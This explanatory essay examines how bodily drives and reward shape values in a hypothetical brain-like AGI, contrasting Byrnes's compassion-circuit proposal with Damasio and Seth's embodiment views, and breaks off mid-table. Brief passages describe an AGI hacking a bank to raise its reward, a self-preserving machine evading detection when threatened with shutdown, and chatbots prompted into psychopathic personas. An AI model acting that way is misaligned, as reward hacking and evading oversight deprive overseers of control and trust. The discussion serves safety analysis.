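# Values grounded in bodily drives and what becomes of them in a brain-like AGI without a body

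## How bodily drives shape what a brain-like learner values

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's and could do what people and whole societies do, such as inventing language or building up a company over years. Much of the concern about such a machine is about what it would want. People's wants start with the body. Infants get hungry, hurt themselves, tire and cling to whoever looks after them, and most grow into adults who mind when somebody else is suffering. A brain-like AGI could learn the way a brain does without having a stomach, injuries or parents. Whether it could still come to care about anyone depends on how bodily needs turn into values.

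### A learner that runs on reward

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses "brain-like" for a machine that would learn the way the brain does, above all by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought reward. Byrnes excludes copies of particular brains and networks that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons, and he does not assume that the machine would have human drives.

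Unlike a brain-like learner, the large language model behind a chatbot begins with pretraining, in which it adjusts itself to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Byrnes points out that the model also learns to produce whatever it learns to predict. If people in those texts answer a frightened stranger kindly, the model produces a kind answer. Brains don't turn predictions into actions this way. A child who hears a word learns to predict a sound, but to say the word, the child has to send commands to its own mouth, and it does that only if something makes it worth doing. As a rule of thumb, Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation and the rest to later training, though he allows that this may stop holding as developers scale up training by reward.

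On Byrnes's account, the share would be zero in a brain-like AGI. It could observe any number of kind acts and learn only how kindness works and what it leads to. Many AI researchers doubt that the field is heading toward such a machine. A sympathiser of Byrnes concedes in the magazine Asterisk that his picture of the brain is of little use for making AI safe if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

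### The learning and steering subsystems

That picture rests on a distinction in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (revised 2026), where Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they start out untrained. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain starts out untrained. This portion, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are useless to the infant, perhaps just a twitch, but experience gradually shapes them into skills and a model of the world.

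The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome builds specific circuits there for specific jobs, such as raising goosebumps in the cold or contracting muscles in a fixed sequence to vomit. When food runs short, one set of circuits produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, slows growth and dulls pain. Byrnes calls a circuit that issues reward or punishment an innate drive. On this view, a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to manage a reputation because their drives differ, although the two learn in roughly similar ways.

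The division leaves open how innate drives can respond to learned concepts. A genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will represent a hawk, because the cortex learns this only after birth. Mice get round this with a second, innate visual system in the brainstem, which detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them flee. But people also have strong feelings about things for which they have no innate detector, such as debt and soy sauce. Byrnes explains these feelings with a large set of learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each takes input from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as tears, goosebumps or reward. Once the prediction is good, merely thinking of something can trigger the reaction.

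Some anatomical evidence fits this model. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed recent atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold most of the neurons but repeat largely the same types, while the greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells produces thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Chen and Macosko also count compassion among the drives the steering subsystem encodes, but a census of cell types cannot establish that by itself. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides reject the basis of the model, because they hold that the cortex comes with specialised abilities already in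 place. Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), lists them among the people who would probably disagree with him most.

### How a hungry child learns to like a flavour

Suppose a three-year-old wakes up hungry and gets a yogurt drink with an unfamiliar flavour. Her energy is low, so her steering subsystem is primed to reward eating. She drinks, and the taste and then the calories bring reward. Her learning subsystem strengthens the links between that reward and what came just before it, including the flavour, the cup and the sound of the fridge. After a few mornings, the thought of the drink seems good before she has tasted it, and she asks for it by name. Her desire for this particular drink is learned, though it grew out of a drive she was born with.

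Kern and colleagues (1993) ran almost exactly this experiment in *The Postingestive Consequences of Fat Condition Preferences for Flavors*. Twenty-seven children aged three and four came to 12 sessions after fasting overnight. Some drank full servings of yogurt in which one flavour was always paired with a high-fat version (954 kilojoules) and another with a fat-free version (277 kilojoules). These children came to prefer the high-energy flavour, though less strongly when they were full. A comparison group only tasted the drinks, at most 16 grams at a time. They came to like both flavours more, and hunger made no difference.

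Calories can create a liking for a food, but younger children seem to develop likings more through routes that don't depend on calories. Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues (2017), in *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, collected 48 studies of children up to the age of three and found that repeated exposure and imitation accounted for most of the learning, with little sign that pairing a flavour with energy played a major part. In one study of 332 infants and toddlers, those who ate artichoke purée with added energy increased their intake least. The 2026 review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* includes an experiment in which Jansen and Tenney gave 39 children of about five a new taste, varying both its calories and whether someone modelled consuming it. The children's preference for the taste rose significantly only when they had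 both the calories and the modelling.

This doesn't refute the chain from drive to reward to desire, since Byrnes counts social rewards as innate drives too. But it does mean that hunger alone doesn't explain even a taste for yogurt, which should be the easiest case. The same review also includes a result relevant to what a learner keeps once the original reward is gone. Rémy and colleagues gave 44 older children two sweet drinks, one with 150 kilocalories and one with none, and later swapped the flavours. The children still tended to prefer the flavour that had first come with calories.

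### Reward as a shrinking deficit

Hunger also has a simple mathematical treatment. Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its internal variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range it needs to survive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined it to reinforcement learning by defining reward as progress towards an ideal internal state, the set point. In the notation of Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the rule is

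reward = β(D now − D next)

where D measures the distance from the set point and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The learner needs some way of sensing its internal state, which is called interoception.

For a worked case, let a single number stand for the child's energy, with the set point at 0 and hunger below it. Yoshida and Man use such a number for some of their simulated agents. They take D to be its square, set β at 100 and let a portion of food add 0.1. Leaving out the little energy an agent burns at each step, one identical portion is worth very different amounts:

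| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

Food is most rewarding to the hungriest child and becomes punishing beyond the set point. This matches the direction of the effect Kern and colleagues saw when their subjects were full.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that a learner who maximises this kind of reward thereby keeps its body stable, provided it discounts the future, meaning that it weights later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Adding up the rewards step by step shows why:

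r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

The starting deficit D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase the left side only by reducing later deficits, and reducing them sooner increases it more. Without discounting, the deficits between the first and last states cancel out, so an agent that nearly starved and then recovered would score the same as one that ate regularly.

In the formula, the brain issues the reward before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the benefit of food from taste and texture, and that errors in this estimate help explain why people overeat very palatable food. Learning is therefore driven by a signal about the body, which a program can compute without having a body. The formula is also limited, because some drives, such as fear at the edge of a cliff, don't look like deficits that something like food or warmth could fill. Loneliness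 might be such a deficit. The Asterisk essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that traced a hypothalamic circuit in mice, in which isolation builds up an unpleasant state that company relieves.

### Four meanings of "disembodied"

People who call an AI disembodied may mean that it has no living tissue, that it has no limbs with which to push on the world and feel its resistance, or that it has no internal signals that rise and fall like hunger, pain or fatigue. They may also mean that it never had a childhood in a body, a long period of dependence in which such signals shaped its concepts while other people fed and comforted it.

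An agent can have something like a bodily drive without having a physical body. Yoshida and Man's agents have no tissue, yet each has an energy level to maintain. Byrnes, answering critics who think intelligence requires a body, cites Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who lived with quadriplegia all his life. Nolan's case is good evidence that a mind can develop without much use of limbs, but it doesn't show whether one can develop without hunger or a mother, because Nolan had both. Byrnes answers the rest of the objection by saying that programmers could supply a virtual body or virtual hormones if intelligence turned out to need them. That may well be right about intelligence, but a machine could be competent and still lack the signals that make people kind.

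The dispute over compassion is therefore mostly about internal signals and childhood. Limbs matter mainly as a source of sensation. Living tissue matters a good deal to those who think only living things can feel, but a learning algorithm receives reward whether it comes from cells or code. If the account of the hungry child is roughly right, her values depended on which signals she had and what was happening around her while they were active. A machine might lack those signals, or might acquire them only after it had formed its idea of what a person is.

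Byrnes expects the signals to be missing by default. A brain-like AGI would have what he calls a reward function slot, a place in the source code where programmers define what counts as reward. They would need to include whatever general intelligence requires, probably including curiosity, and would be tempted to add something profitable, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. The machine doesn't need hunger, pain or social instincts to be intelligent, and nobody yet knows how to write the social instincts in code, though Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that might produce compassion.

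### Understanding suffering and minding it

The word "empathy" covers several abilities that a brain-like AGI could have separately. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another feels or needs. A shopkeeper who sees that a customer's child is hungry and raises the price of bread has cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is having one's own state change with another's, as when a train passenger grows tense at a baby's crying. It doesn't always lead to help, since the passenger can move to another carriage. Compassion is being moved by another's suffering to want it to end.

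Yoshida and Man build cognitive and affective empathy into software agents. An agent with cognitive empathy receives its partner's energy level as additional information. Affective empathy makes the partner's deficit count towards the agent's own D, which they call homeostatic coupling.

A brain-like AGI would very probably acquire cognitive empathy whatever its reward, because anything that works among people does better if it can predict them. Byrnes compares it to high-functioning sociopaths, who he says can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but are not motivated by the answers. He draws partly on knowing a few such people, which is thin evidence about sociopathy. But the logical point, that understanding what others want doesn't require caring about it, holds without that evidence, since hunters also work out what an animal wants in order to kill it.

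A learner with no reward would value nothing. Byrnes observes that if the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, were always zero, the program would produce random outputs forever. A working brain-like AGI would therefore have rewards of some kind, and it would learn from them to want particular things, as the child learned to want her yogurt. If people learn compassion with the help of hunger, pain and being held, what would a learner without those signals come to value?

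## The view that caring needs a body that can be harmed

One view is that a brain-like AGI without a body would value nothing in the way people do. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has argued since the early 1990s that consciousness rests on feelings such as hunger and pain. On this view, a machine with no life to maintain might pursue goals, but it would have nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, and it could know that somebody else was suffering without caring.

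### Feelings and the regulation of life

Damasio starts from homeostasis, which bacteria maintain without knowing that they do. An animal with a nervous system also receives information about its own condition from the heart, lungs and gut, some of it along the vagus nerve straight to the brainstem. For Damasio, a feeling is the animal's experience of this information, and so of how well its life is going. When someone runs short of air, the brainstem detects the shortage, and the person gasps and thrashes about without deliberating until air comes.

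Damasio set out the current version of the theory in a September interview with Nautilus, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026). According to the theory, the cortex supplies images of the world, the brainstem and interoception supply images of the body's interior, and consciousness arises from the images of the interior. The main evidence is clinical. Damasio's group examined many patients who had completely lost consciousness and found brainstem damage in every one, whereas large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness without abolishing it in the same way. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the brainstem also keeps the cortex awake, so damage there would end consciousness even if the cortex produced it.

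### Machines with something at stake

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, applied the theory to engineering. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as researchers often do, leaves out whose goals they are. A chess program's goal belongs to its programmer, whereas an organism's goals go back to its own survival. Man and Damasio therefore proposed machines that would have self-preservation as an overarching goal and regulate their internal states by something like homeostasis. The condition of those states would motivate the machine and let it judge its actions, as feelings do in animals.

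"Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (Man and Damasio, 2019) draws on soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, and cites electronic skins that locate damage and circuits that repair themselves. Such a skin could register degrees of harm, whereas a steel shell would register little until something broke.

Damasio now has a US patent on the idea, according to the USC article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026). Programmers would designate certain internal variables as the machine's "integrity" or "health", and the machine would try to keep them in balance. Damasio, like Byrnes, says a system that only works out what others feel is like a sociopath. An empathic AI would have to plan as if the harms and benefits to other people were its own. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that artificial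 empathy requires vulnerability.

### From looking after oneself to looking after others

A creature that protects itself might still ignore everyone else. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Damasio, try to connect self-protection to care for others. Their central quantity is empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence which future states occur. In a simple world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time.

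A care robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a wheel breaks and the robot can reach only two rooms, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If it breaks down for good, every action leaves it in the same state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. A robot that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period will therefore avoid destruction and anything else that narrows its options.

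Other agents matter because they can widen or narrow those options. A mechanic who can mend the wheel is worth 2 bits to the robot, which gives it a prudential reason to keep the mechanic alive and able to work. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent with a body is part of the world it acts on and controls even itself imperfectly. What it counts as "itself" then depends on which parts of the world move predictably with it, so a partner who cooperates reliably may come to be included. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care and suggest it explains why social animals so quickly identify with others who imitate or move in time with them.

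### What code might leave out

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives a fuller account of why being alive might matter. According to Seth, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals. Its predictions about signals from the eyes mostly help it work out what is there, while its predictions about signals from inside the body mostly help it control the body. For example, a predicted blood pressure acts as a set point, and the body adjusts until the prediction comes true. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience is mainly of objects in space.

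This regulation continues down to single cells. A living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts and the boundary around them, which biologists call autopoiesis, and some of a neuron's electrical spikes may serve to stop damaging chemicals from building up inside it. Software can move from one computer to another because it doesn't have to maintain the chip it runs on. Seth doubts that anyone could separate a mind from a brain in the same way, and he warns against assuming that a simulation has the properties of the thing it simulates: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." He concludes that probably only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily only carbon-based ones, and acknowledges that he may be entirely wrong.

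In *What AI Can't Know*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2026) draws on Buddhist ethics to argue that people pass on ethical wisdom in each other's physical company and that nobody can program compassion. The essay describes an afternoon in the grass with a Zen teacher, Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Companies are already building digital avatars of such teachers. Crockett sees the appeal of a tireless adviser that can quote any sutra and has no bodily temptations, but objects that you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot. The essay explains well what a student would lose, but it is less convincing as evidence that compassion has no other source, because it describes how people acquire compassion.

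### The argument step by step

Nobody quoted so far defends every step, but the strongest combined version of their case is this:

1. A feeling is an organism's experience of how well it is keeping itself alive.
2. Only a system that can fail, and that works to avoid failing, has such a condition to experience.
3. Nothing matters to a system without feelings. It may pursue goals, but they belong to whoever set them.
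4. A vulnerable system that depends on others comes to treat harm to them as harm to itself.
5. Only a system that treats other people's harm in this way will stay kind in situations its designers did not foresee.
6. A brain-like AGI without a body cannot fail in the relevant way.
7. Such an AGI would therefore not feel, would not care, and could not be relied on to act kindly.

The conclusion combines three claims that people often treat as one. Seth argues only that feeling depends on life. The claim that caring depends on life also requires that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't feel. Extending the claim to reliable kindness requires a further assumption about what keeps behaviour steady in unfamiliar circumstances. Someone could accept Seth's whole view of consciousness and still trust an unconscious machine to look after a patient, just as people trust a pacemaker.

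Even if vulnerable agents do come to care about those they depend on, it doesn't follow that vulnerability is the only way to produce care.

### Vulnerability without tissue

Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent sensitive to anything that can change how its sensors, decision-making or means of action work. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that such changes can bring it closer to a state that it cannot recover from and that no outside reset will undo. Fog on a robot's camera is a nuisance if the robot only takes photographs, but a threat if it keeps the robot from finding its charger. Vulnerability in this sense comes in degrees, and because the definition does not mention a biological body, a simulated agent can have some of it.

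*Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) proposes a stricter test, that a system must act to hold itself together and help determine what it is made of and what it can do. A phone can send increasingly urgent warnings about its battery, but it doesn't care whether anyone charges it, because an empty battery has no consequences for the phone, which will work just as well once it is recharged. Being able to fall apart isn't enough either, since whirlpools and soufflés do that too. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that never moves through physical space could in principle be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

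These distinctions put some familiar systems in order:

| System | What it can lose | What the loss does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Battery charge | Nothing lasting |
| Learner with an energy score | Reward | Changes what it learns but leaves its abilities intact |
| Simulated agent that needs a resource to keep its eyesight | Part of its sensing | Makes the resource harder to find |
| Robot with no backup copy | Sensors, motors or the computer it learns on | Can end it for good |
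| Animal | Any part of itself | Can kill it, and it must keep rebuilding itself to survive |

Christov-Moore and colleagues give the example of an agent that is losing its eyesight. The agent is entirely software, yet its losses make further losses more likely, as illness does in an animal. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a recent attempt to build something similar, an engineered "mortal" agent whose requests and refusals help to keep it going. It does not cover the harder physical case, in which the environment can damage any part of the machine, including the hardware that makes its decisions, in ways nobody planned.

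Damasio and Seth both answer that software or a robot would still lack something. In the interview with Nautilus, Damasio granted that anyone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but said people have a "different kind of vulnerability", because a human life runs from birth through growth to decline. He agreed that engineers could program decay into a robot, but said nobody knows enough about robots. He also accepted that a vulnerable machine might become conscious, in a way unlike ours. Seth accepts that robots could have real homeostasis, since they need energy and intact parts, but not autopoiesis, since they don't produce themselves.

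Neither Damasio's answer nor Seth's shows that caring needs living tissue. Damasio describes a difference between human and robot lives but doesn't explain why caring about what happens should require decline in particular. Seth's requirement applies to experience rather than caring, and experts disagree even about that. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts it with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika that life is computational, in which case a program might count as alive. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, agree that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Yet Giulio Tononi's theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, whatever the system is made of.

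If software can be vulnerable, this view becomes mostly advice on how to build a brain-like AGI. Its developers could put an integrity variable in the reward function, let damage to that variable impair the system, and keep no backups, all without muscle or blood. The view would still give reason to doubt that the machine Byrnes expects by default can care, since it would have a drive to increase a bank balance but nothing to lose.

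It is less clear that vulnerability itself would make the machine care. In Crable's description of the proposal, undesired actions upset the machine's balance and good actions restore it. Somebody has to decide which actions those are. If programmers make a robot's "health" drop whenever a patient is in pain, the robot will try to relieve pain, but a direct reward for the patient's relief would have the same effect. The goals would again come from the programmers, which is what Man and Damasio set out to avoid. Christov-Moore and colleagues want care to follow from the conditions under which an agent survives, without anyone imposing it, so their proposal depends on whether vulnerable agents do come to care.

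### Whether vulnerable creatures care

Damasio's best-known patient, Elliott, seems to show that nothing matters without feeling. Nerantzi (2025) retells his case in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*. Elliott was a businessman whose frontal lobe was damaged by a tumour that surgeons then removed. He was left emotionally numb and could barely choose a time for a doctor's appointment. Damasio came to think that Elliott could no longer assign different values to different options. Edge's *Caring Machines* concludes that a machine without feelings would be just as passive, so people have nothing to fear from it.

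Elliott's case is good evidence that human brains use emotion to assign value, but it doesn't show that value has to be felt. A game-playing program chooses its moves by comparing numbers, and nobody needs to suppose that it feels anything. A brain-like AGI would get its preferences from reward. The claim that nothing would truly matter to such a machine is about its experience, and people would be unwise to rely on it for their safety.

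The step from vulnerability to concern for others looks weaker still in the case of psychopaths, a comparison the view's own supporters like to make. Nerantzi describes research in which psychopaths failed to distinguish harming someone from merely breaking a convention, such as talking in class. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Yet Abbott had a body that could starve and bleed like anyone else's, so a lack of vulnerability doesn't explain what he was missing.

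*Caring Machines* makes a similar point about animals. Sharks and dolphins can both feel, but only dolphins seem to feel for others, and they sometimes protect human swimmers from sharks. The essay traces this to the ancient brain circuits that keep parents looking after their young instead of eating or abandoning them. On that account, caring needs its own machinery in addition to what makes an animal protect itself.

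Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that a shark doesn't depend on others as a dolphin does. They claim only that cooperation benefits agents that are sufficiently interdependent, and that this can lead to care. But eldercare is one of the uses they have in mind, and a dying patient can't repair a robot's wheel or widen its options in any other way. She also won't be a predictable partner, so the robot has little reason to include her in its idea of itself, whereas a human carer who has grown fond of her will still sit with her.

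The difficulty grows as the machine becomes more capable because, as Christov-Moore and colleagues note, more empowerment can mean less vulnerability. A brain-like AGI that learned to repair itself, earn money and run its own power supply would need people less and less. Its motive for looking after them would therefore weaken just as it became able to do them serious harm.

The machine would still have a motive to look after itself. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown may only encourage it to evade detection. That danger seems greater in a machine built with self-preservation as its overarching goal, as Man and Damasio propose.

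### Kindness in unfamiliar situations

The practical argument for building machines that care is that rules cannot cover every situation. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at USC, tells Crable that nobody can foresee every decision a flexible AI will make, so it will sometimes do harm that nobody anticipated. Crable imagines a program that schedules surgery and starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more. A nurse who cared about the patients would see the problem without a rule against it. If concern for others were part of what kept a machine going, the machine might also apply that concern in situations its designers had never considered.

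Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, characterises sensitivity to ethical concerns, to a first approximation, as a robust and reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. This describes what we want from a machine without mentioning feelings. A hospital scheduling program would have this sensitivity, in its small domain, if it detected that a sicker patient was waiting and moved her up the list, even on days when this cost the hospital money. Whether a machine needs feelings to do this is an empirical question.

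Some evidence suggests that chatbots' surface kindness is fragile. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student advised by Kaplan, found it easy to prompt chatbots to act like psychopaths or narcissists, and they often became darker than she had asked. Strongly prosocial prompts made them roughly neutral. But these were commercial language models, which learned mainly by imitating text. She had no vulnerable machine to compare them with, so her results don't show whether a body would help.

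Even in people, feeling doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on compassion in AI, accepts that affective empathy can interfere with impartiality, although it also seems to help people develop morally. Damasio told Nautilus that people can care, or fail to care, only if they are conscious of who they are, but that a conscious person may be good or very mean. On his account, then, giving a machine feelings would make it capable of caring but wouldn't determine whether it behaved well.

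### Compassion that nobody feels

Suppose a machine feels nothing, but it notices suffering, works to relieve it, gives up other goals to do so, and behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Philosophers and religious teachers disagree about whether this would be compassion.

Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan Buddhist monk interviewed in Civic AI Network's *Compassion and AI*, holds that an AI would only appear to care. He sees compassion as a way of being that rests on recognising others as equals, and he thinks no one can train it into a system as a skill. Nerantzi gives a more secular reason, which is that one must have experienced pain to understand what it means to harm someone. On this view, a machine might predict exactly when a burn patient will cry out and still not understand what makes the burn bad.

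The opposing case starts from the function of compassion. The machine has compassion if that means another's suffering changes what one tries to bring about, and lacks it by definition if compassion means having a certain feeling. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) add in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that the shortcomings of present systems are poor evidence about whether artificial empathy could ever be genuine. Graves and Compson, writing about healthcare, want AI to be designed for compassion, with the relief of suffering as its explicit aim rather than the stand-in that other systems pursue.

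Whether a machine's lack of feeling matters to the people it helps depends a good deal on what they need. Someone trapped under a collapsed building needs to get out, whether or not the digging machine feels sorry for him. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may want someone to share his grief, and a machine that feels nothing cannot do that, however well worded its replies, though he may still feel better for talking to it. *The compassion illusion* (2025) reports that such systems can reduce loneliness and that users often call them safe and non-judgmental. *In praise of empathic AI* reports that ChatGPT, when asked for empathy, responded warmly while stating that it could not share feelings as humans do, and raises the question of how much such disclaimers matter.

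Real feelings matter if the user would be deceived without them. Seth worries that people who believe a chatbot really cares about them will be more likely to take its advice, even when the advice is bad. In people, visible feeling is a rough sign that someone will keep helping when it becomes tedious or expensive. A machine can show feeling without being steady in this way, so anyone who relies on it needs other evidence of how it will behave when kindness requires a sacrifice.

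## The view that social drives can be written in code

Steven Byrnes thinks a machine could care about people without having a body or anything to lose, if it had the right reward function. In his view, people care about each other because of small circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and in principle somebody could write similar circuits in code. Nobody has done this yet, but Byrnes has proposed a fairly detailed design for a circuit that would produce compassion.

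### Where desires come from

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines reward as a signal in the brain, not something in the world. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese. So code could supply that signal too.

Byrnes traces every human desire, including desires for friendship and justice, back to such signals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives several reasons. One is that researchers have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. Another comes from David Hume. A cortex that only learned to predict its sensory inputs would know many facts, but facts alone don't tell anyone what they ought to do. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines telling someone that they should put pebbles in their ears, with no reason except that there aren't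 any pebbles in there yet. An appeal to help a stranger would sound just as odd to a mind with no drive that made helping attractive.

According to Byrnes, a learned concept stays attractive only while it keeps predicting reward, so developers couldn't make an AGI permanently kind by rewarding kindness for a while and then stopping. He suggests, as a starting point, that anyone who wants an AGI to behave well after a long time in the real world should mostly forget about its childhood environment, though he adds that it does matter. This view gives early care much less weight than the idea that people learn compassion by being fed and comforted.

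Man and Damasio objected that a goal written by a programmer would belong to the programmer. If Byrnes is right, this doesn't seem to count against machines in particular. People didn't choose their drives either, because the genome specified them.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories:

| Drives | Examples | In people? | In a brain-like AGI by default? |
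|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Usually | No |
| Anything else a programmer might add | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Curiosity is needed mainly at the start. A machine that knows nothing has no reason to explore unless exploring is rewarding. An experienced one will look for information because it has learned that information is useful. Curiosity alone might lead the machine to spend its time finding patterns in clouds, so Byrnes expects an AGI to also need something like the brainstem mechanism that draws human newborns' attention to faces.

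Byrnes puts social drives in the second category because people can be highly intelligent without the usual ones. The sociopaths he knew understood science and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives, but weaker evidence that it requires none, since Byrnes thinks even sociopaths have some. He notes that they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

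Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to lack social drives unless someone works out how they function and persuades developers to install them, which would take time that a competitor might not spend. A reward for increasing a bank balance is easy to write, and it would work well until the machine became capable enough to hack the bank. Nobody knows how to write social drives, or even a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, which may sound easier.

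### Whether intelligence needs a body

All this assumes that a machine without a body could be intelligent. Some critics think it couldn't, because people learn by acting on the world and achieve most things by trial and error and in cooperation with others. Byrnes takes a middle position. He expects an AGI to need some range of actions, but calling up a book and opening it at a particular passage might be enough. AGIs could also cooperate with each other. Billions of people developed language and science from scratch over thousands of years, and he sees no reason why billions of brain-like AGIs couldn't do the same.

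Even if intelligence did need more of a body, Byrnes thinks programmers could simulate it. He is more cautious about values. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that human social instincts have always operated in people who grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AGI. He thus concedes that the body may matter to values, though he still expects that the drives themselves can be written in code.

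### The compassion circuit

A drive to relieve a friend's pain has to respond to the thought that a friend is in pain, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent that thought. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it. He set out his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Suppose Ana is walking home after lunch, well fed and in a good mood. She sees her friend Tom sitting on the kerb, wincing and holding an ankle he twisted while training for a marathon.

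Ana's brainstem has rough, innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. When one of them responds to Tom, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). The detectors work only when Ana can see or hear Tom. But one of the thought assessors, the learned predictors described earlier, also comes to trigger the flag, so merely thinking about Tom can switch it on.

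The detection makes Ana look at Tom and think about him. For a fraction of a second, it also draws her attention away from her own bodily signals. Normally, her cortex's concepts of bodily feelings have to match those signals, so the concept of pain would stay inactive while her body is comfortable. Without that constraint, the concepts settle into whatever best fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom. Byrnes compares this to visual imagination, in which parts of the visual cortex stop having to match what the eyes are seeing. Ana is unlikely to notice this brief shift, because attention moves several times a second.

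How Ana reads Tom's feeling depends on what she learned from her own injuries. Her cortex formed a concept of pain from her own bodily signals and learned that pain goes with wincing. A predictor learned that her steering subsystem produced its innate displeasure signal whenever this concept was active. Now Tom's wince weakly activates her concept of pain, which activates the predictor. The predictor gives the kind of output it would give if Ana were hurt, but because the flag is on, her steering subsystem treats it as information about Tom.

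This link would weaken if the predictor learned all the time, since Ana often sees people wince when nothing is hurting her. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while she is paying attention to her own body. When the flag diverts her attention, the predictor still produces an output but doesn't update. The predictor needs Ana's own displeasure to learn from, and an AGI without bodily signals might not have any.

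Other predictors learn from what Ana sees and respond to what a situation means for her. If she has a tyrannical boss, she may tense up whenever the boss approaches, even when the boss seems relaxed. The steering subsystem needs to keep this reaction separate from its estimate of the boss's mood.

So far, Ana's brain has registered that Tom feels bad, which a torturer's brain could do too. Whether she minds depends on what Byrnes calls the friend-or-enemy parameter. If it is positive, Tom's displeasure produces punishment in Ana's brain and his pleasure produces reward. If it is negative, the effects reverse, and his pain satisfies her. Byrnes thinks many circuits affect this parameter. One of them may make Ana see Tom as a friend when good things happen to her around him, for example when he gives her food while she is hungry. If so, hunger helps determine whom people feel compassion for.

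Finally, Ana's arousal jumps when she recognises Tom, and it jumps more when she has more at stake in dealing with him. The larger the jump, the stronger her response. For example, people may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react much more strongly to the boss's moods.

Leaving out many details, the last steps amount to a multiplication:

reward = arousal × friendship × apparent feeling

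Friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and apparent feeling is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram without numbers, so these values are only illustrative:

| What Ana sees | Arousal | Friendship | Apparent feeling | Reward |
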